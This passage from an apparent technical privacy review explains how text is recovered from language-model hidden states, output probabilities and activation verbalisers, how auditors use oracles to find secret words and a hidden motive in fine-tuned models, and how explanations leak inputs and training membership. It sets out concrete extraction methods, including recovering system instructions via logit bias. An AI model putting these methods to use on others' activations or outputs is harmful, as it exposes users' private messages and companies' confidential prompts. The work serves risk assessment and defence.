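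The thorough setting checked more candidate tokens at the end and doubled the number of optimisation steps. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the improvement to the extra candidates, but in a separate test extra steps alone had brought the rate to about 84%, so both changes probably helped. SIPIT was faster and recovered every prompt in their comparison.

The error analysis is more useful to a reviewer than the headline rate. The attack most often failed to recover "the", the comma, "and" and "of". These common tokens are close together in the model's table of token vectors, so a small error can make the attack pick the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the attack almost always recovered them correctly. For Maria's sentence, a typical failure would lose the "a" and keep "Lopez", "biopsy" and "Tuesday".

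The attacker can also tell whether the attack has worked. After choosing a token, the method runs the model on it and compares the result with the leaked hidden state. The accumulated mismatch was around ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct recoveries than for failed ones, so an attacker with thousands of leaked records could discard the failures and trust the rest.

### What stands between a unique answer and a recovered text

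The largest obstacle to both attacks is getting the model's weights, which they need to run the model on candidate tokens. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model, though the company's engineers do. With an open-weight model, anyone who obtains the hidden states can try to recover the text.

Hidden states can leak from logs, caches of intermediate results or datasets that researchers release for interpretability work. In split inference, a phone computes the first layers of a model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which computes the remaining layers.

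The attacker also needs the hidden state at every token position, because the token-by-token attack matches them one at a time. If a system averages the hidden states into one vector (pooling) or stores only the last one, the attacker has to invert a single vector, which is harder. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the last hidden state is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

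The precision of a model's activations matters more for recovering text than the precision of its weights. Developers often round weights to 4 bits each to save memory. When Nikolaou and colleagues did this to Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found no collisions and still recovered all 50 of their ten-token test prompts. Rounding the activations, however, discards some of the information the attacker reads. Von Strauss found no collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models with activations at 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

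A single stored hidden state cannot distinguish all possible prompts once they are long enough. A hidden state with 5,000 entries of 16 bits each holds 80,000 bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 4,700 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible hidden states, so some prompts must share one. However, most possible prompts are gibberish, and an attacker who knows that the text is ordinary English can ignore them. The limit also disappears if the system stores a hidden state for every position.

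Nikolaou and colleagues show that SIPIT is guaranteed to recover the prompt from noisy hidden states if the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates at that position. With more noise, recovery is no longer guaranteed, but the attack may still recover most of the text. Noise may not be a practical protection, because it also degrades whatever the system uses the vectors for.

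There is little evidence on how well recovery works for long texts. The accuracy tests used prompts of 10 or 20 tokens, and a medical record or a contract can run to thousands. In Słowikowski and Majewski's method, an early wrong token disrupts recovery of the tokens after it, so longer texts give more chances to fail. Von Strauss found that hidden states move less per changed token as prompts get longer. Nikolaou and colleagues measured plain distance in GPT-2 and found that the distance between the closest pairs grows up to a moderate length and then levels off. These results are compatible because two long prompts usually differ in more places than two short ones, so the same distance gives a smaller figure per changed token.

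SIPIT is too slow for reading millions of logs but fast enough for reading one, so its slowness is unlikely to protect anyone whom an attacker has singled out. It took about 550 seconds on one GPU to recover ten tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, a 2,000-token document would take about 30 hours, though the true figure would be higher because longer texts make each check slower.

This gives reviewers fairly firm grounds to treat hidden states like the prompt itself when someone stores or shares them for every position, at normal precision, from a model that others can run. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that such hidden states deserve the same legal protection as the prompt. They contrast this with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued in 2024 that a language model's parameters are not personal data. That opinion concerned what a model keeps from its training data, so it doesn't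 settle the status of hidden states computed from a user's message.

The theorem also implies that if a probe can't find a patient's diagnosis in the hidden states, the diagnosis is almost surely still there in some form, and a different method might find it. For the same reason, direct inversion is a useful control when testing an activation verbaliser.

### Recovering prompts from output probabilities

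Even if a company keeps its model's hidden states private, the probabilities it returns can reveal them. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a model can be trained to reconstruct some prompts from another model's next-token probabilities. The prompt might be another user's message or a business's confidential instructions to its chatbot.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, explain why so much gets through and use the explanation to build a stronger attack. At each step, a language model multiplies its final hidden state h, which has D entries, by a fixed matrix W to get V logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In turning these into probabilities, the softmax divides every term by the same total, which cancels when one compares two tokens i and j:

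log p_i − log p_j = (w_i − w_j) · h

Here w_i is the row of W for token i. Each such difference is one linear equation in the D unknown entries of h. D independent equations determine h, so about D + 1 log-probabilities contain all the information in the hidden state. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues put V at 100,277 and use an estimate of about 4,600 for D, so the full list of probabilities can vary in only about 4,600 dimensions.

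An outside attacker doesn't know W, so they can recover h only in scrambled form. But the scrambling is the same every time, so a model can learn to recover the text despite it. (The same structure lets attackers recover some of a model's parameters.) A few thousand of the right log-probabilities therefore reveal as much as the final hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that this state should almost surely identify the prompt.

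The earlier attack used the full list of probabilities from a single step, which was large and took a lot of resources to collect. With the compact version, Nazir and colleagues could use many steps of the model's answer. This helps because an answer often reveals different parts of the prompt at different steps. In one example, the attack recovered the word "afraid" from the prompt only after the model began writing about fear.

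The attack was trained on 2 million instructions and tested mainly on Llama 2 Chat, a 2023 model. It exactly recovered 51% of instructions similar to those in its training data, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. On a set of programming requests, it exactly recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the earlier method.

The last comparison reflects differences in the data available to the attacks as well as in their design, because the earlier method that reached 17% used only the text of the model's answers. The best earlier attack that used probabilities recovered 8% of the same requests. When Nazir and colleagues limited their own attack to one step, it recovered only 3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more of the answer, which the compact representation made practical.

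The attack was less successful on other targets. It recovered 13% of prompts exactly on a set of ordinary conversations with Llama 2 Chat. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered at most 22% of the programming requests and 5% of the conversations. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training makes it less likely to repeat its prompt.

Confidential system instructions were much harder still to recover, and the attack got only some of their words. It also worked poorly on models it had not been trained on. On the base version of Llama 2, which has had no chat training, asking the model to repeat its prompt worked better than inversion. The best wording recovered 62% of the programming requests, while inversion recovered 48%.

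Few services return thousands of log-probabilities directly, but attackers have obtained them piece by piece from services that offer logit bias, which lets customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Nazir and colleagues point out that removing this feature blocks this particular attack, though it also inconveniences customers who rely on it.

Even if a model returns no probabilities, an attacker can still try to recover the prompt from the text of the answer. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers an attacker who sees a single answer to a user's hidden prompt, and another who collects many answers from a chatbot to recover its system instructions. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to take a response and predict the prompt's tokens in reverse order. It counts finding any prompt that could have produced the response as a success, even if the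 user typed different words.

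## Checking what tools that describe activations in words reveal

Direct inversion is meant to recover the user's text, whereas an activation verbaliser produces a description. That description may omit most of the user's words, but it can also include information that isn't stated in the text, such as the writer's likely age or a fact the model learned in training. To measure how much extra information the description leaks, a reviewer needs to know what the viewer could already learn from the text, the model's ordinary answers or an inversion attack.

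### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a verbaliser that answers questions. A researcher runs the target model on a text, saves the activations, and passes them to a second model, the oracle, with a question such as whether the text is positive. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target model. Its prompt has a placeholder token for each saved activation, and at each placeholder, early in the network, the software adds the saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

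h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already there, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about the hidden instructions in a conversation, such as the tone the assistant has to adopt. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle receives activations from up to 20 neighbouring tokens and has to write the tokens just before or just after them. Writing the earlier tokens means recovering text from activations, so the training includes inversion even if nobody plans to use the oracle for it.

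Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, took 10 GPU-hours. The cost is therefore unlikely to deter an attacker who has the weights of a model this size.

### Turning an activation into text and back

An oracle needs someone to think of a question. Natural language autoencoders don't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. The verbaliser takes an activation h and writes an explanation z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

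L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²]

Here AR is the reconstructor and E is the average over many activations and explanations. The verbaliser earns a higher reward when its text helps the reconstructor match the activation more closely, and this reward requires no labels for what the activation contains. In early experiments, some pairs drifted into garbled text that only the reconstructor could use, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now start by training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text up to each position.

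They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

where h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, which means that the remaining squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from always guessing the average.

The 60% to 80% score compares two vectors, as does the error that Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for images. It doesn't measure how much of the text the explanations contain or how many of their claims are true, so a reviewer can't use it to determine the amount of leakage. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training even as the score rose. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training kept improving reconstruction while the explanations became less useful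 for working out when a book was written.

The explanations sometimes quote the text word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an explanation can't copy everything, because it has fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But that limit doesn't protect short messages such as Maria's sentence, which has only nine tokens.

How much of the text a verbaliser quotes also depends on its design. Bazzani and Mossing's basic verbaliser, which reads one activation, repeated 2.8 consecutive tokens from the text on average, while a version that reads 12 neighbouring activations repeated 11.2. A reviewer who has measured quotation in one version of a tool should measure it again after a change like this.

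Natural language autoencoders also take much more compute than oracles. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. The autoencoder then generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Mass surveillance would therefore take a lot of compute, but analyzing a short message from one person is practical.

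Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging activations over many positions before describing them, to reduce the number of descriptions needed. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because the signal was concentrated at one position. Signs that a model had made up a fact were spread over the whole made-up passage, so averaging made them easier to detect until the averaging window grew larger than the passage. A personal trait that affects a whole document might also survive averaging, even where a date or a name does not, though they didn't test this.

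### Secrets, added facts and personal traits

Auditors want verbalisers because a model can use information that it doesn't state. To test verbalisers, researchers train models to withhold information. In one test, named after the game Taboo, a model gives hints about a word but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word wasn't in the prompt, so it had to come from changes that fine-tuning made to the model.

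Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and described the difference in words, which revealed the secret word for most of their Taboo models. Before a model had generated any tokens, they could also tell what it had been fine-tuned to do. The most informative positions came before the user's message. A company that fine-tunes an open model on confidential material therefore risks exposing the purpose and content of the fine-tuning, as well as what its users type.

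Anthropic tested natural language autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor with the autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data. With other interpretability tools but no autoencoder, the auditor succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Recovering facts about people more closely resembles a privacy attack. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about details such as country of origin and favourite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Without the oracle training, the open-weight models were right about 5% of the time.

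However, the fine-tuned open-weight models correctly answered open-ended questions about these people more than 80% of the time when asked directly. An attacker who could talk to the model would have learned far more by asking it than by using the oracle. The oracle could still help if the developer had trained the model to refuse such questions, or if the attacker had saved activations but couldn't query the model.

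Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that treated the user as a man or as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. Even an oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions scored 91% with its best training setting, and only 65% with the next best. But fine-tuning had made each model treat every user as the same gender, so this test is closer to the secret-word test than to profiling a real person.

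Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations come closer to profiling because they mention traits of individual users, such as gender or occupation, that the context implies. An auditor might use these explanations to check whether a model treats women and men differently. Someone who runs the same tool on activations from a stranger's message is performing attribute inference.

The traits may also be wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began to answer, based on very little evidence. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A customer-facing dashboard that showed the same explanations would have labelled English speakers as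 native Russian speakers.

### When the attacker has activations but not the text

Bazzani and Mossing measured how well a verbaliser reveals traits that a model doesn't report when asked. They used 901 blog posts by authors in three age groups, 849 English essays by writers with nine native languages, and 996 prose excerpts from three historical periods between 1700 and 1920. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer.

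Qwen3-8B then guessed each trait in two ways, once from the document and once from verbalisations of its own activations at four to eight positions in the document. It did better from the verbalisations for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question tested. Such traits help a model predict the next word, so training on that task encourages it to represent them, but its training as a chat assistant probably never taught it to name them.

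Bazzani and Mossing also gave the documents to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, which did much better from the text alone, though it did worse on age than on the other two traits. The verbaliser therefore seems to reveal less beyond what can be inferred from the text than the comparison above suggests. An attacker who has someone's blog posts would do better to give them to a strong model than to verbalise Qwen3-8B's activations. Bazzani and Mossing don't report whether Opus 4.8 would do better with both the text and the verbalisations, so a small additional leak remains possible.

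Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model with the full text would probably score well on all of their tests.

These tools are therefore most useful to an attacker who has activations but not the text, as in split inference or after a leak of saved activations. Such an attacker can't give the text to a stronger model instead unless they first reconstruct it.

### Rebuilding the text as a control

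A verbaliser can answer correctly without learning anything about how the target model works. Suppose the target model has read a sentence about Japan, and someone asks the verbaliser which currency the country uses. If the verbaliser can recover "Japan" from the activations, it can supply "yen" from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using six sets of factual questions from earlier research on verbalisers. Given the original text and the question but no activations, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64%, the same as LIT, a trained verbaliser that reads the activations at every position of one layer.

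The researchers then trained a separate inversion model on 8.8 million web passages to rebuild text from activations. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B the question and this rebuilt text instead of the original.

| Question about | Correct from verbalised activations | Correct from rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 79% | 82% |
| A food's country | 45% | 59% |
| An athlete's position | 66% | 58% |
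| An athlete's sport | 84% | 76% |
| A product's company | 67% | 68% |
| A star's constellation | 41% | 42% |

Rebuilt text did at least as well as the verbaliser on four of the six sets. The verbaliser led by eight points on the two sets about athletes, which were also the largest. Rebuilt text had its biggest lead on the food set, which has only 36 questions.

The inversion model could do this because it recovered the text almost perfectly, scoring about 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases two texts share. When the model had only the last token's activation, its score fell to between 6 and 13. Its reconstructions kept the sentence structure but got the facts wrong. One changed a release date from May 2, 2003 to September 23, 2003.

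The results for a single activation are also less clear. Li and colleagues compared inversion with Patchscopes, an older method that inserts one activation into a model without special training. Patchscopes did clearly better on three of the six sets, but it had one attempt for each of the model's 32 layers and counted as correct if any attempt contained the answer. With one attempt from one layer, it was right only 6% to 16% of the time, and the better of the two inversion models beat it on five of the six sets.

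This result is discouraging for interpretability, because a high score on such questions doesn't show that a verbaliser has extracted anything beyond the input. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* likewise attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to "text inversion", in which the oracle recovers nearby text and paraphrases it.

If an attacker can recover nearly all of the text from the activations, as this result and the theorem on hidden states suggest, withholding the verbaliser does little to protect privacy. Li and colleagues' inversion model took roughly 96 GPU-hours to train. A reviewer can apply their control by running an inversion model on the same activations and trying to answer the same questions from the rebuilt text. If the verbaliser does no better, it leaks almost nothing extra to someone who can train an inversion model, and the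 main risk comes from giving people access to the activations.

The two kinds of tool differ partly in purpose. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which tries to make verbalisers invent less, calls its verbaliser an "inverter" and describes its aim as recovering the information in an activation.

The control has a limited range because Li and colleagues tested older verbalisers on factual questions, not natural language autoencoders on personal traits. A free, ready-made verbaliser could also help people who would never train an inversion model themselves.

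Rebuilt text also can't account for secrets that were never in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes applying a verbaliser to three models' activations on the same text. Each model had a different secret word, and the verbaliser produced a different answer for each. When the asset is something a model learned in fine-tuning, it is more useful to compare the verbaliser with an attacker who questions the model directly.

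### Invented details

Some of what a verbaliser reports comes from neither the text nor the target model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people whose names fitted their backgrounds, and LIT named the right country for 72% of them. When they shuffled the details so that names no longer indicated the country, LIT was right for only 3%. It had apparently been guessing from the names. A verbaliser could likewise report that Maria Lopez comes from Spain just because of her name.

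They also tried the reverse, fine-tuning the verbaliser on invented people whom the target model had never encountered. LIT then gave correct details 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the detail. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each detail had at most ten possible values, but the target model's activations couldn't have contained the facts. This suggests checking the verbaliser separately before release, because one trained on private records might expose them in its descriptions whatever activations people feed it.

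Natural language autoencoders also produce made-up details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Errors in names and quotations give users only limited protection, because the theme is often the sensitive part.

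The reconstructor could be used to check an explanation's details if true descriptions rebuild the activation better than false ones. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on one released autoencoder. The right explanation rebuilt the activation better than one from a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. It did better than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. Denamganaï counted the verbaliser's own explanation as true, so errors already in it could have moved the result toward 50%.

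An attacker could probably use such a tool to tell Maria's sentence from one about football, but not to confirm that the appointment is on Tuesday. Exact inversion is more dangerous in this respect. In Słowikowski and Majewski's attack, the attacker could check whether the recovered text was right by comparing its hidden states with the leaked ones.

Repeated sampling is a better check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle for the secret word ten times per item and kept an answer only if at least 80% of the samples agreed. This left 19.4% of the items, but 94.3% of those answers were correct, compared with 46.6% without the filter. Out of 100 items, an attacker using the filter would get about 18 correct answers instead of 47, but could trust nearly all the answers that remained. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*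 (2026) also found that oracles tend to be more confident in their correct answers, with an AUC above 0.66 for all four oracles it tested. A high error rate is therefore weak protection when an attacker has many activations and needs only a few reliable answers.

### Secrets the tool misses

Testing only a verbaliser's written answers can also make it look safer than it is, because its scores for the possible answers can reveal information that the written answers don't. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. When asked to detect whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear, one oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. But the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83.

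Verbalisers usually fail on activations from an unrelated model. When Li and colleagues trained a verbaliser based on Mistral's Ministral model to read Llama's activations, it got between 0% and 20% right on the six sets of questions, while the version based on Llama got 41% to 84%. They acknowledge that better training might have helped, and *One Adapter Pair per Model* had much more success by translating activations first. By contrast, Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that reconstruction on fine-tuned copies of the original model got noticeably worse only for the largest model they tried.

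Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the same fine-tuned model it will vet can make it worse at detecting what that model hides. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". For models that gave hints and had no other fine-tuning data, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

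The oracles that failed to name the word still contained it, since a probe could identify it from their activations at well above chance. Removing the oracle's fine-tuning from a few middle layers made the correct word more likely again, so the training had apparently changed how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words, and the differences were smaller for models trained to refuse direct questions about the secret. The effect may not extend to natural language autoencoders. Anthropic started its autoencoder from the model with the hidden motive, and the explanations still revealed the motive. But if an oracle finds nothing in the model it was trained on, a reviewer should also try a probe and an oracle trained on the original model before concluding that the information is safe.

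## Checking whether explanations and internal signals expose people in the data

An explanation can expose the person it is about or someone whose record helped train the model. Suppose a bank's model refuses Maria Lopez a loan, and the bank sends her a report that scores how much each fact about her counted. Anyone who obtains the report may be able to work out her income from the scores, even if the model never trained on her data. To expose someone in the training data, an attacker who already has that person's record can submit it and use the resulting explanation to judge whether the model trained on it.

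A method can be nearly harmless to one of these people and bad for the other, so a reviewer has to test for both.

### Working back from a score to the input

Luo and colleagues' attack on Shapley reports is easiest to understand for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the explaining software treats the inputs as independent, the Shapley value of input i is

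φ_i = w_i (x_i − x̄_i)

where w_i is the weight, x_i is Maria's value and x̄_i is the average value in the reference data. Suppose income, in thousands of dollars, has a weight of 0.5, the average income is 40, and the report credits Maria's income with 10 points. Then

x = 40 + 10 / 0.5 = 60

so she earns $60,000. Oksuz and colleagues cite a proof by Toma and Kikuchi that exact Shapley values from a linear model let an attacker reconstruct the private input without error. The attacker needs the weight and the average, but these are the same for every customer, so reports on records the attacker already knows can reveal them.

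Rounding the scores mostly protects inputs that hardly affect the model's output. If the bank rounds to whole points, a score of 10 could be anything from 9.5 to 10.5 before rounding, which puts Maria's income between $59,000 and $61,000. If the weight were 0.05, the same income would earn 1 point, and rounding would leave a range from $50,000 to $70,000. Consistent with this, Luo and colleagues recovered the features that mattered most to the model more reliably than the rest in their tests on commercial services. Unfortunately, those are also the features a refused applicant most needs explained.

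Commercial services generally approximate Shapley values, and many of their models aren't linear, so the exact formula doesn't apply. But a complicated model can be close to linear over a small range of inputs, which lets an attacker learn an approximate inverse. Of the four kinds of model that Luo and colleagues attacked, neural networks were generally the most vulnerable.

For a linear model, a raw gradient contains only the weights, which are the same for every applicant. An applicant's income enters a Shapley explanation only because the formula multiplies the income weight by the difference between her income and the average.

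### Rebuilding faces from saliency maps

A saliency map explains a model's decision about an image by scoring each pixel or region. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao and colleagues attacked a model that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. Their attacker has a user's emotion scores and saliency map, perhaps from a data breach, and uses them to reconstruct the face with a network trained on other photographs. A separate classifier then tries to identify the person.

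Adding a saliency map multiplied identification accuracy by up to 33. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so in that comparison the emotion scores alone can have identified at most 3% of the faces. The gain was much smaller, up to 2.4 times, when the attacked model was built to recognise celebrities, because its output already contained a lot of information about who was in the picture.

The amount of leakage depended heavily on the type of map. Raw gradients leaked relatively little. Gradients multiplied by the input leaked the most, because the multiplication puts a distorted copy of the photograph into the explanation. Grad-CAM, which blends activations from a late layer into one coarse map, fell in between. When the attacker had the separate activation maps that Grad-CAM blends, accuracy was up to 42 times higher than with the emotion scores alone. Developers use these separate maps for debugging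 and rarely show them to customers, so a review that covers only what customers see could miss the worst leak.

Maps that focused on the face also gave better reconstructions than maps that highlighted the background. The emotion model's accuracy made no difference, because Zhao and colleagues were recovering a photograph that someone had just submitted rather than one from the training data.

These results may somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because the attacker's photographs came from the same collections as the victims' and probably showed many of the same people. Attack models trained on different data still benefited from explanations, but less. When the service released no maps, maps predicted with a stand-in model still raised accuracy by up to 2.15 times.

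### Guessing traits the model never received

Even if a bank leaves race and sex out of its model, the model's explanations can reveal them. Duddu and Boutet (2022) tested this in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, using census, criminal-justice, law-school and credit-card records. They trained classifiers to guess both traits from four kinds of explanation and measured success by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect attack. When the model's inputs included both traits, the average F1 was 0.92 for race and 0.88 for sex. Without them it was still 0.83 and 0.77, because other facts about a person can indicate their race and sex.

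F1 overstates an attack's success when most people belong to one group. If 70% of credit applicants are in the larger group, an attacker who puts everyone in it has a precision of 70%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.82. With the traits removed, the attack on the credit records had an F1 between 0.79 and 0.81 for race, at a precision of about 70%, so it may have revealed nothing about individual applicants.

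Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations expose more than predictions do, but their tables support this only when traits such as race and sex are among the model's inputs. With those traits included, the clearest gain was for race in the criminal-justice records, where F1 rose from 0.69 with predictions to between 0.95 and 1.00 with explanations. With the traits removed, an earlier attack that used only predictions averaged 0.83 for race and 0.79 for sex, about the same as the attack on explanations.

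In that second setting, the attacker also chooses the inputs, so already has the person's other details. A classifier could try to guess race directly from those details. Duddu and Boutet reply that the model must have memorised something about race and sex, because no single input correlates much with either. But I can't rule out the simpler explanation that the attack infers these traits from the other inputs. Many weak clues can add up, and a model that never received either trait had no separate record of it to memorise.

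### How explanations give away training records

In membership inference, the attacker already has the whole record. Training tends to push a classifier's decision boundary away from the training records. Close to the boundary, a small change to an input can alter the prediction, so a gradient-based explanation contains large scores. Far from it, the scores are small and close together. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this into a test. They measured the spread of the scores,

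Var(φ) = Σ (φ_i − φ̄)²

where φ̄ is the average score, and called a record a member if the spread fell below a threshold.

The test worked on shopping records and Texas hospital stays, which have hundreds or thousands of yes-or-no features. On census and diabetes patient records, neither the test nor an attack that used the model's loss did better than guessing. The models trained on those two datasets were almost as accurate on new records as on their training records (85% on both for the census), so there was little difference for any attack to detect.

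The test failed on images for a different reason. One image model had overfitted, with 97% accuracy on its training pictures and only 29% on new ones, but the spread of the scores varied so much from picture to picture that a single threshold couldn't separate members from non-members. The test also failed on SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over many noisy copies of the input.

Shokri and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped an attacker who already knew the loss. Explanations therefore matter most when a service returns only a label and an explanation, or when the attacker doesn't know the correct label and so can't compute the loss.

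They also examined explanations that consist of the training records that most influenced a decision. These are far more dangerous, because a training record often appears in the explanation of its own prediction. For data with many features, an attacker could reconstruct almost the entire training set. Unusual records influence more decisions, and people from minorities were at high risk of exposure.

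### A stronger test on images

Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, accounted for variation between pictures by judging each one separately. They trained shadow models with and without a given picture, then checked which group's explanations the real model's explanation resembled more. Their best version summarised each explanation by adding up the absolute values of its scores. The table gives its results on image classifiers they fine-tuned on five collections, for gradients multiplied by the input and for an approximation to SHAP. "Caught" is the share of members it identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

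| Images | Gradient × input: AUC | Caught | SHAP: AUC | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.78 | 20.3% | 0.62 | 0.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 0.72 | 2.2% | 0.59 | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.64 | 9.3% | 0.55 | 0.6% |
| House numbers | 0.60 | 1.5% | 0.53 | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | 0.52 | 0.9% | 0.50 | 0.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the single-threshold test had an AUC of 0.56 and identified 0.12% of members, about as many as guessing would. The newer attack raised the AUC only to 0.64 but identified 9.3% of members.

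The results for food pictures averaged 20.3% but varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points. The lowest result in the table was for SHAP scores on traffic signs, which leaked almost no information on average.

When Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the model's loss for CIFAR-10, it identified 5.4% of members, fewer than the attack on explanations. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that explanations reveal nothing about membership beyond what the loss does. However, it comes from one dataset and one model, and they leave open whether combining the two signals would work better than either alone. Fine-tuning with differential privacy made their attack little better than guessing.

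Raw gradients exposed members about as much as gradients multiplied by the input, although the multiplication had made a large difference to the recovery of faces. Shokri and colleagues explain that an attacker who already has the record can do the multiplication, so it reveals nothing new. The single-threshold membership test failed against SmoothGrad, but Duddu and Boutet still inferred race from SmoothGrad explanations in the criminal-justice records, with an F1 of 0.99, when race was an input.

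### Distance to a counterfactual, and what a false-positive rate means

If training pushes the boundary away from training records, members should also tend to lie further from their counterfactuals. Pawelczyk and colleagues based an attack on this distance, which needs only one counterfactual per record. Oksuz and colleagues report that, on home-loan records with one method of generating counterfactuals, the attack reached an AUC of 0.679 and caught 5.13% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With several other combinations of data and method, on census and diabetes records, it was close to random.

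Suppose an attacker has 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 are members. At the rates for the home-loan records, the attack flags

0.0513 × 1,000 ≈ 51 members and 0.01 × 99,000 = 990 non-members

so about 5% of its accusations are correct. If half of the candidates were members, the precision would be

0.0513 / (0.0513 + 0.01) ≈ 84%

with exactly the same attack. Researchers usually test on equal groups, which is why published precision figures can look so much better than an attacker's real prospects.

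The 5% is still about five times the 1% chance that a randomly chosen candidate is a member. An attacker who starts with better information gets more from the attack. For example, someone who has a list of a hospital's cancer patients and knows that the hospital trained its model on half of them is close to the 84% case.

A lower false-positive rate helps even more. If the attack on food pictures kept its average rates, it would flag 203 of 1,000 members and 99 of 99,000 non-members, so two thirds of those it flagged would be members.

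### Disturbing the important pixels

Liu and colleagues used explanations more indirectly. Their attack disturbs the pixels that an explanation ranks as most or least important and tracks how the model's confidence falls, which differs between members and non-members. On CIFAR-100, the attack had an AUC between 0.915 and 0.931 and identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

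The comparison without explanations showed that only part of this success comes from them. Liu and colleagues also ranked the pixels with seven explanation methods that work quite differently, and the AUCs varied little, which suggests the same thing. Turning off the explanations would therefore remove some of the risk, but probably not most of it.

The AUC is far higher than the 0.72 that Huang and colleagues reached on the same collection, but the share of members identified at the strict setting is similar. The two studies attacked different models and gave the attacker different information, so the results can't be used to rank the attacks fairly.

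Ma and colleagues' attack targets only the records that look especially vulnerable, which gives it high precision on a small group. A reviewer should therefore check unusual records separately, even if an attack does little better than chance on average. *DeepLeak* compared 15 explanation methods and found that leakage depended more directly on properties of the scores, such as their sensitivity and sparsity, than on which method produced them. It reduced leakage by clipping, masking or adding noise to the scores.

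### Language models and the problem of dates

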